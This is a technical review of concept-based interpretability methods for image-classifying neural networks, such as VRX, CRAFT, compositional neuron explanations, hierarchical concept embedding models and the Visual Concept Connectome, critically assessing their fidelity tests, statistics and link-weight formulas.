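*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents VRX, a method that includes the relationships between concepts. VRX first finds the main concepts for each class with a version of ACE that ignores most of the background. For "fire engine", these might be the grille, the bumper, a wheel and the ladder. It then represents an image as one graph per class, in which every concept connects to every other. Each edge records the positions of its two concepts and has a learned weight. A second network passes information along the edges and learns to reproduce the original network's class probabilities.

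These edges connect parts of the same object, such as a wheel and a ladder, and unlike the edges of the explanatory graph, they have weights. The weights control how information flows in the copy, but they don't measure how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one in the original network.

Ge and colleagues show how closely the copy's predictions match the network's in examples, but do not give an overall fidelity rate. They did test the explanations on the original network, though. They took 119 images that the Xception network had misclassified and used VRX to find the concepts that counted against the correct class. They then replaced those parts with better examples from other images of that class:

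| Change to the image | Images still misclassified, out of 119 |
| --- | --- |
| Better examples of the concepts VRX identified | 5 |
| Random patches instead | 117 |
| New examples of concepts that were already good | 115 |

VRX therefore identified changes that corrected almost all of the mistakes. However, pasting a typical piece of a fire engine into a photograph also adds evidence for "fire engine". Pasting the same pieces over parts that VRX had not identified would be a useful comparison. VRX also attributed 108 of the 119 errors to both the concepts and their arrangement, so it rarely separated the two.

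Ge and colleagues also tested arrangement more directly by training a network on toy buses, tanks and military vehicles, with each type shown in only one pose. When the network misclassified vehicles in new poses, VRX mostly gave the parts positive contributions and their arrangement negative ones. Adding 450 training images of military vehicles in varied poses raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose made no difference. This supports the diagnosis, although the researchers already knew about the bias because they had created it.

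### Model extraction

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) presents concept-based model extraction and measures the extracted model's fidelity to the network. The method first predicts labelled concepts from the network's activations, using whichever layer works best for each concept. It then trains a decision tree or linear classifier to predict the network's answer from those concepts.

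| Task | Fidelity of CME | Fidelity using Net2Vec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of a simple figure | 100% | 24.5% |
| Shape and size of a simple figure | 99.3% | 38.3% |
| Species of a bird | 74.4% | 73.8% |

The first result reveals little about how the concepts combine, because the class is itself one of the concepts. The second is more informative because the images include every combination of shape, size, rotation and position, so no concept can stand in for another the way windows stood in for wheels. A copy that relied on rotation instead of shape would soon give different answers from the network. In this setting, high fidelity is good evidence that the explanation uses the right concepts, though it doesn't show how the network computes them.

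For birds, Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the network relies on information outside the 112 labelled concepts. They base this on the lower accuracy of a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. It was 75.7% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the original network.

Some of the missing fidelity may come from errors in reading the concepts rather than from the network's use of other information. On the two simple-figure tasks, CME and Net2Vec gave very different results for the same networks, so fidelity can depend heavily on the method used to extract the concepts. In the bird experiment, CME predicted at least four concepts wrongly for a quarter of the test images. When Kazhdan and colleagues used the correct concept labels instead, 32 concepts were enough to identify the species with over 96%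 accuracy.

Mutahar and Miller also use a decision tree in their method, TreeICE, but they build it from the concepts that ICE discovers. They found that people could interpret it more easily than ICE's explanations. A tree can show how concepts depend on one another, such as when a wheel matters only if a window is present. But when the rest of the network is linear, ICE's sum of concept contributions is already exact apart from the residual, so an apparent interaction in the tree may only reflect how the tree approximates that sum.

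### Replacing the last layer

Some recent methods replace part of the network with something easier to understand. In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) examine an existing method that replaces the last layer with k-means clustering. The method clusters the pooled activations of each class's training images, then gives a new image the class of the nearest cluster centre. The explanation is that the new image resembles the training images in that cluster.

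On photographs of 200 bird species, a ResNet34 was 79.1% accurate with its original last layer and 78.6% accurate with the clusters. These accuracies are consistent with the two versions giving the same answer for as few as 57.7% of the images, but they probably agree on many more because both use the same activations.

They may also use different features to classify images. The original layer's weights for a species had an average cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the activations for that species, compared with 0.93 for a single cluster centre. Boubekki and Clemmensen take this as a reason to prefer the centres, which represent the images better. But the original weights separate species, and as with concept vectors, a direction that separates groups need not represent them. If every species appears against a similar sky, the sky will affect the centres even if the original layer doesn't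 use it. The centres then misrepresent how the original network distinguishes the species, even though they represent the images well.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also developed a version that clusters the activations at each location and chooses the class with the most matching locations. It was 75.2% accurate on birds when it used only the network's last block. Adding the two preceding blocks made the maps more detailed but lowered accuracy to 52.8%. As with discovery and importance scores, the explanation became less reliable when it included earlier layers.

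*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) builds a concept bottleneck model from concepts that a network has already learned. A sparse autoencoder finds the concepts, and GPT-4.1 names each one from example images, then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept. A new layer on top of the unchanged network learns to predict these labels, and a final linear layer predicts the class from the concepts.

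To keep the explanations short, De Santis and colleagues limit the number of concepts needed to make up 95% of the summed absolute contributions to a class. For contributions of 3, 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, that number is three. With an average of five concepts, the model was 72.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the original ResNet50 and 62.2% for the best earlier bottleneck model they tested.

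Accuracy can be misleading because of leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. In a test on bird images, an earlier method almost matched the original network's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction, even when the concepts were random words. That method labelled each concept only on images from the classes assigned to that concept, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning a class. De Santis and colleagues avoid this by labelling images from all classes. Their real concepts then did better than random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but not with ten or more.

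The bottleneck model's final layer shows exactly how that model combines concepts. It describes the original network less directly, because it learns from the true labels rather than from the network's predictions. The concepts may also change. De Santis and colleagues treat the name of each autoencoder concept as only a hypothesis, so they train new detectors from the labelled images. If GPT-4.1 gives the name "wheel" to a concept that actually responds to dark circles, the new detector may learn to recognise wheels instead.

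De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that how the concepts are predicted remains a black box. They suggest adding more bottleneck layers, mainly to reduce leakage. This would make the design more like hierarchical bottleneck models, which arrange concepts in levels.

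## What does splitting a concept into sub-concepts show?

Several methods split a concept into narrower or simpler ones and arrange them in a hierarchy. Whether the hierarchy shows how the network builds the concept depends on what "sub-concept" means. Papers use the word for at least three different relations, often without specifying which.

### Kinds, parts and ingredients

A blue jay is a kind of jay, so every photograph of a blue jay is also a photograph of a jay, though some photographs of jays show other species. Comparing the sets of images that contain each concept is enough to establish that one concept is a kind of another.

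A wheel is a part of a car, and the evidence for this is its position within the car's outline. It is not a kind of car, because a photograph of a loose wheel shows no car.

A network can detect a curve in an earlier layer and use the result to detect a wheel in a later layer. Establishing this requires tracing the weights between the layers, or changing the curve's activation and checking whether the wheel's activation changes too. Images alone are not enough.

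Two concepts can be related in more than one of these ways, but evidence for one relation is not evidence for another. Wheels are parts of cars, and in InceptionV1 they are also ingredients of the car detector that Olah and colleagues described. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads are kinds of dog head, and the network's detectors for them are ingredients of a more general dog-head detector. But a number plate is part of a car even if the network doesn't use it, and the road under the tyres may be an ingredient of "car" without being part of one. A network could also detect jays first and pick out the blue ones later, so that the kind comes after the general concept.

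### Splitting a concept with CRAFT

When one of CRAFT's concepts is hard to understand, Fel, Picard and colleagues look for its sub-concepts in an earlier layer. They take the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, run them through the network up to that layer, and factorise the activations there. The vectors this factorisation finds are the sub-concepts. One can repeat the procedure in a still earlier layer.

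Fel, Picard and colleagues describe the result as a hierarchy of concepts. The sub-concepts come from an earlier layer, but the network does not necessarily use them to compute the original concept. The original concept's strength is used only to choose which crops to keep, and the second factorisation is then fitted to reconstruct the earlier activations of those crops. If most of the crops for "wheel" also show asphalt, "grey, grainy surface" may become a sub-concept of "wheel" even if it has no effect on the strength of "wheel". The sub-concepts could equally be kinds of wheel, or parts such as spokes.

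Two experiments tested whether people find the sub-concepts more coherent than the concepts they came from. The participants were 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 with no expertise in it. In the first experiment, they saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each person did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. In the second experiment, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better.

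| Result | Experts | Lay people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the intruder among a concept's crops | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the intruder among a sub-concept's crops | 74.81% (p = 0.18) | 67.03% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept's group | 76.1% | 74.95% |

The improvement in finding intruders is small, at less than one extra correct answer per person in 15 attempts. For the experts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The preference for the sub-concepts is much clearer (p < 0.001 in both groups), but it is also less surprising, because a crop will usually fit better in a narrow group of similar crops than in the wider group that contains them. The experiments did not include sub-concepts found by a second factorisation in the same layer, so they don't show that moving to an earlier layer helped.

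Both experiments measure coherence, which helps a person interpret a concept, but they don't measure how much a sub-concept contributes to its concept. CRAFT computes Sobol indices only for the effect of concepts on the class output and does not quantify the link between a sub-concept and its concept. One could in principle vary the strength of "curve" in the earlier layer, run the layers in between and record how much the strength of "wheel" changes. The change could be zero even if people found "curve" perfectly coherent.

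### Describing a channel with a formula

Network Dissection gives each channel a single label. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced that label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They scored the formula the same way, by its intersection over union (IoU) with the mask of the channel's strongest activations.

Suppose the channel's mask covers 1,000 pixels and labelled water covers 2,000, with 600 pixels in both. The IoU for "water" is 600/2,400, or 0.25. If only 900 of the water pixels are not blue, and 570 of those are in the mask, "water AND NOT blue" scores 570/1,330, or about 0.43. The score rises because excluding blue water removes 1,070 pixels outside the mask and only 30 inside it.

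There are too many possible formulas to try, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. They start with the best single concepts, extend each with every other concept using AND, OR or NOT, keep the ten best formulas and extend those again. They applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one channel, the label "bullring" had an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula covering bullrings, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but not football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

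Some of this gain is automatic. A limit of ten concepts still allows every shorter formula, so the best available score cannot fall. An IoU of 0.099 also means that only about a tenth of the pixels covered by either the formula or the mask are covered by both.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88 meaningful channels, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as types of tower or things found in bathrooms. Another 28 had formulas like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as a detector of vertical rails, a concept with no label in the dataset. Only ten had a formula that narrowed a concept by excluding something, such as water that isn't blue.

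The terms joined by OR in the sports-ground formula are kinds of sports ground. But a cradle is just a place where vertical rails occur, not a kind of vertical rail or a part of a rail detector. So a formula may fit well without listing any sub-concepts.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to weaker activations. They divided each channel's activations into five ranges and found a formula of up to three concepts for each. The average IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for ordinary formulas and 0.05 for single labels. But the IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, and the formulas in the lowest range were mostly of the type "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same sort of formula, so the formulas with the greatest overlap were the least informative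 about what the network had learned.

The higher activation ranges were more informative. One channel responded to streets in general at moderate activations and to more specific street scenes at higher ones. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Across all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of channels responded to unrelated concepts, though they caution that such judgements are subjective.

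Other extensions widen the vocabulary. Some let formulas include relative position or a hierarchy of categories, in which a cat also counts as an animal. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses an image-segmentation model to mark the pixels for any concepts the user names. A user who suspects that a neuron detects rails could add "vertical rails" to the list without labelling any images by hand. For the highest activations of a ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's masks and 0.070 with human labels.

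### When a channel fires and how the network computes it

Beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula up to a given length. For formulas of up to three concepts, the two searches gave different results for 9% of channels in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The optimal search improved IoU only slightly. For the ResNet-18 channels where the results differed, average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

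Some of the disagreements matter more than the scores suggest. In about a quarter of the DenseNet-161 cases, the two formulas had exactly the same IoU but connected their concepts differently. One pair was:

- (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

A ball pit in a dining room would activate the channel under the second formula but not under the first. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so the two formulas cover the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first makes a claim that can't be checked against any image in the dataset. The images don't determine when the channel would fire, so they are even less able to show how the network computes its activation.

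The same limit applies when the images do determine the formula. A channel could respond to water that isn't blue because it receives a positive input from a water detector and a negative input from a blue detector. It could also respond to the texture of murky ponds, in a network with no separate detector for water or blue. The formula "water AND NOT blue" would describe both channels equally well, but only the first would combine separate signals for water and blue. Removing the blue detector would make that channel respond to blue water too.

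Mu and Andreas tested whether their formulas could predict the effect of changing an image. The channel for non-blue water strongly supports the class "swimming hole", so they made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole. The prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks trained on the same scenes. This is better evidence than overlap, because it shows that the colour of the water affects the prediction. But recolouring the water changes many channels at once, and the experiment doesn't identify which earlier concepts the non-blue-water channel depends on.

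Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as "causal proof" that a network encodes a concept. They studied only layers near the output and left open how concepts are "formed and composed" between layers. "Compositional" in the name of their method refers to the structure of the description, not the structure of the network.

### Models with a built-in hierarchy

Another approach is to design a network that contains a hierarchy from the start. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, do this with hierarchical concept embedding models (HiCEMs). These build on concept embedding models, which resemble concept bottleneck models but represent each concept by a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. An ordinary concept embedding model computes one embedding for the concept being present and another for it being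 absent. It then mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

embedding = p × (present embedding) + (1 − p) × (absent embedding)

A linear layer predicts the class from the embeddings of all the concepts.

Hill and colleagues found that concept embeddings contain finer distinctions than the labels used to train them. They first train an ordinary concept embedding model with a broad label such as "contains vegetables". They then train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings from images where the model detects vegetables. They treat each concept the autoencoder finds, perhaps onions or carrots, as a candidate sub-concept and label the images that activate it. They repeat this with a second autoencoder for images without vegetables. Finally, they train the HiCEM on both the broad labels and the new ones.

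Inside the HiCEM, the image first gives a preliminary embedding for "contains vegetables", from which the model computes an embedding and a probability for each sub-concept. The probability of the parent concept is

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

where p⁺ is very nearly the highest probability among the sub-concepts of "vegetables present", and p⁻ is the same for "vegetables absent". Suppose onions have a probability of 0.9, carrots 0.3, and the likeliest sub-concept of absence 0.2. The probability of vegetables is then ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Raising carrots from 0.3 to 0.8 changes nothing, because onions are still the likeliest.

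In effect, the parent concept counts as present if any one of its sub-concepts is. This works when the sub-concepts are kinds of the parent, since a dish with onions contains vegetables whether or not it has carrots. It would be wrong for parts, because a wheel is not enough to make a car. Hill and colleagues also chose this rule themselves, so it isn't evidence of how a network learns to combine concepts. The model also computes "onions" from a preliminary version of "vegetables", whereas ingredients come before the thing they make.

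Hill and colleagues checked the discovered sub-concepts against true labels that they had withheld from training. The score below is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the sub-concept above a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The control has the same architecture but was trained without sub-concept labels.

| Images | HiCEM | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.86 |
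| Simple shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Hill and colleagues matched each withheld label to the discovered sub-concept that fitted it best and dropped matches that scored 0.7 or less on this measure. The averages therefore leave out the sub-concepts that matched nothing, which makes the scores look better. The comparison with the control is more informative, and the HiCEM did better than the control on every dataset. Adding the hierarchy reduced accuracy only slightly. The HiCEM was 78% accurate on ImageNet and 74% on birds, compared with 79% and 76% for the ordinary concept embedding model.

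ImageNet has no suitable labels for sub-concepts, so Hill and colleagues named them automatically and asked 20 people about them. They asked whether a sub-concept was an example, or kind, of its parent. People answered yes, or that the two were the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. "The same thing" accounted for 7.3 percentage points of that 67.9%, and in those cases the method had not found anything narrower. People also agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. The names and labels are therefore far better than chance, but many are still wrong.

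A person can also test directly whether a sub-concept affects a HiCEM's predicted class, by correcting the model's sub-concepts and seeing whether the prediction improves. Some corrections raised accuracy, while others had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On images of birds and kitchens, corrections helped a HiCEM more than they helped an ordinary concept embedding model with the same sub-concepts. The corrections are crude, though, because marking onions as present sets the probability of every other sub-concept of "vegetables present" to zero, even if the dish also contains carrots.

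*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds further levels, so that a broad concept can split into "apple" and then into "red apple". Its autoencoder has a small dictionary of finer concepts for each sub-concept and uses it only when that sub-concept is active. The design therefore ensures that "red apple" never appears without "apple", so this pattern isn't a discovery about the images. On a new set of computer-generated kitchens, the only dataset with true labels for both levels, the average scores were 0.80 for sub-concepts and 0.79 for the level below. Class prediction accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the two-level model's on all five datasets.

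The deeper model also drops the rule that takes the highest probability. It computes the probability of "apple" from the preliminary embeddings, before taking any variety of apple into account, so changing the predicted probability of "red apple" does not change the probability of "apple". The varieties still affect the final embedding for "apple", which in turn affects the predicted class.

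## How does the Visual Concept Connectome weigh links between concepts?

People design the links in hierarchical models. Kowal and colleagues developed the Visual Concept Connectome (VCC), named after maps of the connections in a brain, to measure links in an ordinary trained network. A VCC is a graph for one class of images. Its nodes are concepts discovered in several layers, plus a final node for the class, and each link from an earlier concept to a later one has a weight between 0 and 1.

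Kowal and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly a concept spread over many channels in one layer affects a concept in another layer, which methods such as CRAFT, IBD and the explanatory graph do not do.

### Nested segments

Building a VCC requires 50 images of the class, a trained network and a list of layers to study. For "tow truck", the method starts at the last layer on the list and divides each image into segments by clustering locations with similar activations. If this separates the truck from its background, the method then clusters the activations within each separately in the layer below, and repeats this down to the earliest layer on the list. Every segment therefore lies within a segment from the layer above.

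ACE, by contrast, divides images by colour before the network sees them, so its segments are the same for every layer. Kowal and colleagues compared the average size of the segments, as a share of the image:

| Block of ResNet50 | Receptive field (pixels) | ACE | VCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43 | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 99 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 211 | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 435 | 2.1% | 47.9% |

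*Visual Concept Connectome* presents the growth of the VCC segments as evidence that they suit each layer, but adds that this growth is expected by design. The nesting alone would produce it, since dividing a segment can only make smaller ones. The segments also grew, from 7.5% to 50.1%, in MViT, a transformer whose activations can depend on the whole image from the start.

### Clustering the segments

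The second step turns segments into concepts, much as ACE does. The method blanks out everything outside a segment, enlarges the segment to the network's input size and runs it through the network up to the layer where the segment was found. It does this because activations from the original photograph could contain information from outside the segment, although using them would be quicker. The method then averages each channel over all locations and sorts the segments from all 50 images into 25 clusters with k-means. It drops the small clusters, and the centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.

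The rule for dropping clusters affects how many concepts a layer appears to have. The minimum cluster size rises with what seems to be the number of segments in the layer. At the average sizes above, the first block of ResNet50 would have about 1,200 segments, or 48 per cluster, and the minimum would be about 32. The last block would have about 100 segments, or four per cluster, and the minimum would be about 9. The rule could therefore keep a cluster of average size in the first block but would drop one in the last.

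### The weight of a link

Kowal and colleagues weigh the link from "curve" to "wheel" with interlayer TCAV, their extension of TCAV to pairs of layers. They first train a concept activation vector, v, on the earlier layer's activations for curve segments and random images. Then, for each wheel segment, they test whether a small step along v in the earlier layer would bring the later layer's activations closer to q, the centre of the wheel cluster. The link weight is the fraction of wheel segments for which it would.

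If a is the earlier layer's activations for one wheel segment and f represents the layers in between, the sensitivity should be

S = −∇‖f(a) − q‖ · v

where ‖f(a) − q‖ is the distance to the centre. The minus sign is necessary because a step that brings the activations closer makes the distance shrink. However, Kowal and colleagues print the formula without it, although they explain that a positive score means moving closer. Taken literally, their formula counts the segments that move away, so a link with an intended weight of 0.9 would get 0.1.

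The paper also gives two thresholds for the link weight. The equation counts sensitivities above 0, but the algorithm in the supplement counts those above 1. Zero fits the rest of the method better because the significance test treats a weight of 0.5 as neutral, and a threshold of 0 gives that weight when positive and negative sensitivities are equally likely. With a threshold of 1, a concept with almost no effect would get a weight of 0. The "1" may be a misprint.

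An invented example shows how the intended version works. Suppose the later layer has a single activation for "wheel", and four wheel segments have activations of 4, 4, 4 and 8. Their centre is 5. More curve raises the activation at the same rate in all four segments, which brings the first three closer to the centre and takes the fourth further away. The weight is 0.75. (With the printed sign it would be 0.25, and if each unit of curve adds one unit of wheel, a threshold of 1 would make it 0 with either sign.)

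Now suppose the activations are 6, 6, 6 and 2. The centre is still 5 and more curve still raises every activation, but only the last segment moves closer to the centre, so the weight falls to 0.25. Curves have the same effect on the wheel activation in both cases, but the weight differs because it measures whether they make a segment more typical of its cluster, not whether they strengthen the wheel activation.

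The same problem arises with more than one activation. A k-means centre is the average of its cluster, so the segments' differences from it cancel out. If a step along v changes the later activations in the same way for every segment, the sensitivities, each multiplied by that segment's distance from the centre, must add up to zero. Some segments then move closer to the centre and others move away, unless the step has no effect on the distances. In a real network, the ReLUs between the layers make the step's effect vary between segments, so the sum need not be zero. A high weight could therefore reflect a real difference in how segments respond, but it could also come from an uneven spread around the centre.

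Kowal and colleagues give two reasons for using distance. It penalises activations that match the centre poorly, which should reduce noise, and it gives a single number whose gradient takes little computation. A measure of how far the activations extend in the direction of q would also give a single number, and that number would always rise when the activations contained more of the wheel concept.

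Like the original TCAV, interlayer TCAV does not measure the size of an effect. Schnoor and colleagues explain that a TCAV score near 0 indicates mostly negative influence. A faint line in a VCC can therefore represent a concept that consistently pushes segments away from the later concept's centre, rather than a weak contributor.

The vectors may also encode correlated concepts, such as the road beneath the wheels, a weakness of CAVs that *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out. Cutting out segments should reduce this problem, because the wheel examples then contain less road. But the classifier compares these segments, which have blank backgrounds, with random images that appear to be whole photographs, so it could separate them partly by the blank areas. Using random segments as the negative examples would remove that clue.

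Like TCAV, the Visual Concept Connectome uses a significance test. The test uses 20 sets of random images and excludes links whose weights don't differ reliably from 0.5. It would not remove an effect caused by the spread of the segments or by the blank backgrounds, because either effect could appear in every run.

### What the graphs look like

Some of the links are easy to interpret. In a VCC for "tow truck" that covers all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" in the eighth layer link to "wheel on the road" in the ninth. A three-layer graph of GoogLeNet for "jay" has separate concepts for blue jays and other jays in its last layer. The links from bird parts, branches and background in the layer before are meant to identify what these two concepts are made up of.

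The wheel and the asphalt also lie within the "wheel on the road" segment. Nested segments make such pairs likely to appear in a graph whether or not the network builds one concept from the other, so only the link weight can support the claim that the network builds "wheel on the road" from the wheel and the asphalt.

Kowal and colleagues also computed statistics for graphs that included every layer, averaging over ten classes each for VGG16, MobileNetv3 (a small convolutional network) and MViT. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end. The branching factor, which describes how widely the links spread, ranged from 5 to 15 before it also fell to about two.

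These counts depend on the method as well as the networks. The clustering starts with 25 clusters, so no layer can have more than 25 concepts, and a peak of 20 is close to that limit. The two concepts at the top layer are usually the object and its background. But the silhouette method, which chooses the number of segments, can't evaluate a single cluster, so it divides each image into at least two segments at that layer. The average segment there covers about half the image, which suggests that the method usually chooses two. The stricter minimum for clusters in late layers would lower the count further.

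For four-layer graphs, the supplement compares a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with one trained by CLIP, which learns to match images with captions:

| Block | Concepts, ImageNet | Branching factor, ImageNet | Mean link weight, ImageNet | Mean link weight, CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 0.414 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 0.476 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.917 | 0.634 |

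From results like these, Kowal and colleagues conclude that networks have many weak concepts in early layers and fewer, stronger ones in later layers. However, four blocks have only three gaps between them, so the fourth value, 0.917, must be for links from the last block to the class. For those links the method uses the original TCAV score, which involves no cluster centre, so comparing 0.917 with the other three weights gives little evidence about whether concepts become stronger with depth.

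On the ImageNet network, the three average weights between blocks do not rise steadily, and all are close to the neutral value of 0.5. If most earlier concepts helped to build the later ones, and the weights measured this well, the averages should be clearly above 0.5. However, strong links in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

The branching factors suggest that the graphs are dense. In the last row, 2.9 is almost the number of concepts, which makes sense if the branching factor counts the links arriving at each later node. If so, each concept in the second block has links from about 5.5 of the 10.4 concepts in the first, and the proportions are similar in later blocks. A typical concept would then be linked to more than half of the concepts before it, so the presence of a link is little help in identifying which of them matter most.

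Kowal and colleagues also found that link weights into the class varied more in transformers than in convolutional networks, which they suggest might help explain why transformers classify better. This explanation is speculative because they compared only a few networks, which differ in many ways. They also found fewer early concepts in networks trained on stylised images or with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels. This result is easier to explain because both kinds of training make colour or texture less reliable cues.

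### Removing concepts and adding up paths

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing them. For 50 ImageNet classes, they chose one concept at random in each of four layers, subtracted a multiple of its vector from the activations, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell as the multiple grew. In all the networks tested, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. On MobileNetv3, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions, where a smaller area means a faster fall.

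Random directions are an easy comparison, though. A concept vector is an average of real activations, so subtracting it removes something that many images contain, while a random direction mostly points away from the activations real images produce. Concept vectors from a different class would have been a harder test. The experiment also tests only the graph's nodes, not whether suppressing "curve" weakens "wheel".

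For the links, they defined the average path strength (APS). It takes every path from a concept to the class, averages the weights along each path, and then averages the paths:

APS = (1/P) Σ [(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_L)/L]

where P is the number of paths, L is the number of links in each, and w₁ to w_L are the link weights along one path. They compared the APS of each concept with the sum of the class logits that the network gave to the concept's segments when it saw them alone. The two were positively correlated on VGG16, ViT-b (a transformer) and four other models. Kowal and colleagues show this with plots and don't report the strength of the correlation in their text.

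Influence in a network, however, multiplies along each path and adds up across paths. If a small increase in "curve" raises "wheel" by 0.5 times as much, and an increase in "wheel" raises the car logit by 0.4 times as much, the effect along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A second path through "headlight", with effects of 0.3 and 0.2, adds 0.06. If the same four numbers are used as link weights, the first path averages 0.45 and the second 0.25, so adding the second path lowers the APS from 0.45 to 0.35 even though it raises the true influence from 0.2 to 0.26.

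Averaging the weights along a path is also misleading when one link has no effect. If "curve" has no effect on "wheel", it can't affect the class through "wheel", however strongly "wheel" affects the class. The average still counts the second link. Multiplying the VCC's weights would not solve this, because they are fractions of segments, not rates of change. A link that hardly affects any segment can have a weight of 0.5, or even 0.9 if its tiny effects nearly all have the same sign.

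The correlation might also come mostly from depth. With ResNet50's mean weights from the table, a typical concept in the first block would have an APS of about 0.59, because its path includes all four links. The figure rises to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.92 in the later blocks, as the high TCAV score at the end makes up more of the average. Later segments are also much larger, so the network will probably give them higher class logits. If the plots combine concepts from different layers, APS and logits could rise together even if the weights between hidden layers were meaningless. It would help to test each layer separately, and to divide each logit sum by the number of segments, since a large cluster can have a high sum just because it has more segments.

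### A tricycle misread as a rickshaw

In one example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. To find out why, Kowal and colleagues built a VCC for both classes, divided the photograph into nested segments, and matched each segment to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts. The background and the tricycle's collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards, and most segments were closer to the rickshaw graph overall. The photograph also lacked things typical of tricycle pictures, such as children.

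The supplement describes a church that the same network classified as a vault. The door matched a church concept, but the area around it, including a cement frame, matched vault concepts.

These explanations are plausible and identify the layer where the resemblance begins, which a heatmap of the input would not. But they rely on distances between segments and concepts, and the matching makes little use of the link weights. Kowal and colleagues say only that the hood and background may have caused the error. Painting over the hood would have tested this, as Ge and colleagues tested VRX by replacing parts of the image.

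### Cost and choice of layers

On one Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card, a four-layer VCC takes an average of 15 minutes to build, and a VCC of every layer takes 36 hours. Each VCC covers a single class, so building them for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at that speed would take about ten days with four layers and more than four years with every layer.

Users therefore have to choose which layers to include, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no method for choosing them. They suggest building a large graph and removing the nodes and links with the lowest APS. The full graph would take just as long to build, and the removal would rely on APS, an average that misrepresents how influence passes through the network. They also note that the VCC could change if the number of segments were chosen differently, although they found that the silhouette method consistently gave meaningful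 segments.

### Later alternatives

Some later papers criticise the VCC's scope. *Decompose the model* (2024) contrasts class-by-class methods such as the VCC with its own approach, which finds one set of concepts for the whole dataset, so a single "wheel" concept could appear in the explanations of both cars and tricycles. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) objects that the VCC doesn't fully explain how a network's components correspond to the concepts it learns.

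Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe the VCC as a summary of a class and propose a graph that can trace individual images. Their Interlayer Concept Graph rewrites the earlier layer's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, passes this sum through the layers in between, and measures how closely the result aligns with the later concept's direction. It then uses integrated gradients to divide this alignment score among the earlier concepts. Each link therefore has a size and a sign, which the VCC obscures by counting positive sensitivities.

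They also ran deletion and insertion tests on the earlier concepts, recording the alignment with the later concept instead of a class logit. On 100 ImageNet images and several pairs of layers in ResNet50, integrated gradients identified the influential concepts better than the other attribution methods they tried. Sometimes the alignment rose above its original level when only the concepts with positive links were present, and returned to that level once those with negative links were restored. These tests give much more direct evidence than the correlation between APS and logits, because they change the earlier concepts and measure the effect on the later one.

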